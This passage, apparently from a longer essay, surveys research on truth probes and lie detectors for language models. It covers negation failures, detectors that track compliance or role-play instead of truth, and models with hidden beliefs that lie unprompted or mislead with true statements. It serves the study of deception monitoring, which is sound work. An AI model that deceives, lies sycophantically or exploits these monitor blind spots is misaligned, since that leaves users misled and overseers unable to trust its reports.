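Probes trained with labels had trouble too. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on a topic left out of training. For scientific facts, accuracy at three layers was 81–83%. When they negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing.

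A probe that ignored the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, since the 82% or so of its answers that were right for the original facts would now be wrong. The actual accuracy lies between that and chance. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

CCS did little better on such statements, scoring 50–57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because "true" and "false" are assigned to the probe's outputs in whichever way gives the higher accuracy. At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned which sentence of each pair contained a negation, even though subtracting the averages should have prevented this.

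Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that could pass for truth on their original data, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". More varied data can eliminate some of them. But a researcher can label only statements whose truth she can establish, so she can't easily separate "true" from "true and verifiable". Nor does logical consistency help, because for any property P,

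Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

"True and commonly believed" therefore satisfies the main condition of CCS as well as "true" does.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), proposed an explanation for the failure on negations. They found that truth occupies two dimensions of activation space. One direction separates true from false statements in general, and along another the separation reverses when the statement contains a negation. In simplified numbers:

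| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 |

A probe trained only on the first two rows cannot distinguish the directions. If it adds the two numbers, it gets +2 and −2 for the statements without "not", but 0 for both statements with it. Training on all four rows identifies the general direction. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on this finding correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies.

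The results depend on the layer, however. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUC of about 0 on negated statements, meaning they almost always ranked false ones above true ones. In the middle layers, they became accurate on both kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing, not a general fact about how it represents truth.

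A researcher who had tested her probe at layer 7 on new statements without negations would have seen no sign of a problem, because its scores were already close to perfect.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Recent tests go beyond negation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but the same probes reached an AUC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie.

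In *sycophantic lying*, a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In a second kind of lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie because it goes against what the user expects. A probe that tracked only factual truth would rank these statements backwards and score near 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectations would score near 1, so a score of about 0.55 fits neither reading.

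A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them, so the activations do contain a direction that works for all of them, which the narrower probes had missed. However, shifting activations along this general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, whereas shifting them along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour correct answers. The direction with the most general reading may therefore not be one the model uses to answer truthfully.

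Ying and colleagues could also predict how well a probe would transfer. The usual cosine similarity between two probes' directions explained 56% of the variation in transfer. They did much better with a version that takes account of how much the activations vary along each dimension:

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)).

Here w_A and w_B are the directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records this variation. Suppose the activations vary a lot along one dimension (variance 100) and hardly at all along another (variance 0.01). The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look nearly opposed. The formula above gives them a similarity of 99.91/100.09, or almost 1, because they differ only where the activations barely vary. This measure explained 98% of the variation. Two probes can therefore look very different and still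 give nearly the same reading of every state in the test data.

Transfer also depends on the version of the model. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on the other kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies, the AUC was 0.74 for the original Llama 70B model but 0.62 for the version trained to chat. A developer who checks a probe on one version can't assume that it will work as well on another.

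*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that representations of truthfulness deteriorate when a statement merely looks different from the text a model trained on, even for models that usually answer correctly. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts transfer less well to harder statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic.

### A flat-earther's answer

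When the deception probe flagged a model for playing a company spokesperson, it was unclear whether the probe had detected an intention to deceive or a role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which similar readings give different results. They told three language models to play characters such as a flat-earther, an astronomer who follows Ptolemy, or a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They then asked questions on which the character is wrong, both with and without the role. The 8,916 answers include both "yes" and "no" to whether the Earth travels around the Sun.

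They define a lie as an answer that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. By this definition, the astronomer's "no" is a lie, even though it agrees with what the character believes. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user who reads the answer is misled either way. A probe that doesn't flag the answer as a lie may be reading the character's beliefs correctly, but it isn't detecting lies as they define them.

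At first, most of the eight earlier probes that they tested did well. But all the false answers followed an instruction to play a character and all the true ones didn't, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same instruction. They also built three tests that set truth against a rival:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer is the more probable one.
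- **Persona's belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but it doesn't tell the model to express the belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the false one, "[11]", follows it.

These are the AUCs for the new probe and four of the earlier ones on Llama 3.3 70B:

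| What the probe trained on | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
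| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same kinds of statement, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the first row is the same kind as the deception probe described at the beginning. It did worse than chance when both answers followed the same instruction. Its score of 0.032 in the last column means that it nearly always rated the obedient false answer as more truthful than the disobedient true one. Only one of the eight earlier probes scored above chance in that column, and it ranked answers backwards in some of the other tests.

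The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data include questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so truth no longer goes together with compliance or likelihood. They admit that this makes its perfect scores on the three tests unsurprising. The characters were not in its training data, so its scores with them, at least 0.900 on all three models, are better evidence.

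They don't claim to have found every rival. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect in all three tests but scored only 0.171 when both of a character's answers followed the same instruction. Something else must have caused the low score, and nobody has identified what.

### Lies that nobody asked for

In most of these tests, a prompt makes the model say something false. Developers worry more about a model that lies for reasons of its own. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, approached this case with 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. These beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and affected their behaviour on other tasks.

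Across 31 models, four lie detectors had worked better on ordinary prompted lies when the model was more capable. On the models with hidden beliefs, all the detectors that used activations or answer probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still did well. It averaged 82% accuracy over lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to confirm the beliefs.

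Even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss some deception, because true statements can mislead. Someone who ate the last slice of cake, for example, might truthfully answer "I had an apple" when asked about it. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some language models reliably deceive this way. "False" and "deceptive" are therefore rival readings too, and a test set in which every deceptive answer is false can't separate them.

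In all these experiments, the researchers know the relevant facts, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, so they can build cases where a character's belief differs from the truth and label them correctly. The guardian of the diamond lacks this advantage, because the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in cases that people get wrong. A researcher can imitate the guardian's situation by hiding facts from the people who provide the labels, but she then has to assume that a reporter that passes this test will also be honest about facts that no person knows.

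### The mind-reader who knows German

The rivals so far have been other properties of the text. When the decoder itself knows a lot, the meaning may also come from the decoder's own knowledge. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, gives the example of a mind-reader who knows German and examines someone who doesn't know it well enough to recognise verbs. The subject's brain still responds to the letters on the page. The mind-reader could use their own knowledge of which words are verbs to combine those responses and find a pattern in the subject's brain that occurs whenever the subject sees a German verb.

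A probe as large as GPT-4 could probably use a tiny language model's activations to detect situations that involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, even if the tiny model fails every question about them. Goedecke notes that researchers guard against this with simple probes and interventions.

A decoder that produces descriptions in ordinary language can't be simple, because writing them requires a great deal of knowledge. The most cautious approach is the logit lens, which applies the network's own output layer to an internal state and can't compute anything that takes several steps.

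Suppose a model has to complete "The currency of the country whose capital is Warsaw is". If the lens returns "Poland" in a middle layer, it can't have copied the word from the prompt or the answer, because "Poland" is in neither. But the model may only associate Warsaw with Poland, without using Poland to find the currency. A swap like the one described earlier could test whether it does use Poland.

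*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the whole model as the decoder. It takes an activation from one prompt, inserts it into a second prompt designed to bring out what it contains, and lets the model continue. The answers can be much richer, but more of their content may be guesswork. If we insert the state for "Warsaw" at X in "The currency used in X is" and the model writes "złoty", the model may have derived the currency only after the insertion, from a state that identified the city but contained no separate information about its currency.

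### Describers and what they already know

In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, when the other model is told to talk like a pirate, the trained model learns to predict this style of speech from the other model's activations.

The training answers in such a case follow from the prompt. An activation usually retains most of the text that produced it, so a describer can succeed by recovering that text and answering as any reader would. Its answers would be correct, but they would contain nothing we couldn't learn from the prompt. Such a describer is equivalent to the human simulator, with a language model in place of the human.

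In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues found that a model could do well on the datasets used in earlier work without any access to the activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the model that wrote them rather than in the model under study.

A better test uses facts that the describer can't get from the text or its own training. Suppose researchers teach a model that an invented person called Mara Quill lives in Oslo, then record its activations for the sentence "Mara Quill opened the door".

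| Who has learned the fact? | The describer answers "Oslo" | The describer gives another city |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model under study | The fact came from the activation | It guessed, or the activation lacks the fact |
| Only the describer | It used its own knowledge | It did not use its own knowledge here |

The answer "Oslo" in the first row is good evidence only if the describer gets the city right for many invented people, since it might guess a single city by luck. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues report this kind of success with describers that could recover facts and harmful tendencies that further training had given a model. Neither appeared in the input text, so describers can convey more than the prompt contains. But success with planted facts doesn't guarantee that a description of some other state is more than a guess, and readers can't tell a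 fluent guess from a fluent report just by reading it.

Short descriptions of sparse autoencoder features face a similar difficulty, since they scored about as well on large random networks as on trained ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that such a score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active but doesn't establish what the feature does.

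### Which claims need assumptions about causes

Joshi and colleagues use a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about networks by the evidence each claim needs. Their example is a chat model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A state predicts refusal | Accuracy on new prompts | Whether the state affects refusal |
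| Changing the state changes how often the model refuses | Interventions on a range of prompts | Whether this is the model's usual mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
| On this prompt, a certain change would have caused refusal | Running the same prompt again with that change | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

Someone can check the first claim simply by collecting more prompts of the same sort. But a correct prediction doesn't support the second claim. Suppose an earlier layer detects harmful requests, and this both switches on a state h and makes the model refuse, while h itself has no effect. Half of the requests are harmful, and the model refuses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Then

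p(refusal | h is on) = 0.9,

but if an experimenter switches h on for every request,

p(refusal | do(h is on)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

which is the usual rate. A monitor that only reads h would work well here. It would stop working if another model, or further training, broke the connection between h and the earlier layer, and its past accuracy would give no warning of that.

Neither kind of evidence can separate two properties that always vary together, like ripeness and redness in the earlier apple example. Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for a set of readings that the available evidence can't separate. More data of the same kind doesn't make this class smaller, but a ripe green apple would, because it has one property without the other.

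Applying a finding to new situations also requires assuming that the relevant causes work the same way there. Geiger, Harding and Icard hoped that success on new cases would single out the right account of a network. Testing on new cases can eliminate wrong accounts, but only if those cases differ from the old ones in the respect that matters.

### An account that passes every test and is wrong

A very small network shows how an account can fit all the available inputs and still describe the wrong computation. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1. A middle neuron copies the first input and the output copies the middle neuron, so the second input has no effect. In all the data, the two inputs are equal, so the network only receives (0, 0) or (1, 1).

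Suppose a researcher believes that the network copies its *second* input through the middle neuron. Her account predicts every output correctly and passes every interchange intervention on that neuron. For example, if she takes the neuron's value from (1, 1) and puts it into a run on (0, 0), the output becomes 1, as she expects. All four ways of pairing the two inputs agree with her account, so its IIA is 100%. Her map isn't contrived either, since it matches one variable to one neuron.

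The account fails as soon as the network receives (1, 0). She predicts 0, and the network outputs 1.

She could restrict her account to cases where the two inputs are equal. Her predictions would then be correct, but she would still be wrong about which input the network copies. To find out how the network computes its output, she has to change one input without changing the other. Similarly, a probe for truth may track compliance instead if the true answers in its training data are also the compliant ones.

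Testing more inputs reduces the risk but can't remove it. For any finite set of tested inputs, someone could build a network that computes its answers one way on all of them and another way on the next input. Researchers have to assume that training didn't produce such a network, which is more plausible for some new inputs than for others. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and answers, whereas models that take on harmful roles often do so over long conversations. A developer who relies on their probe in long conversations has to assume that the direction still separates true answers from false ones after a hundred messages. She can partly check this by testing the probe on such conversations.
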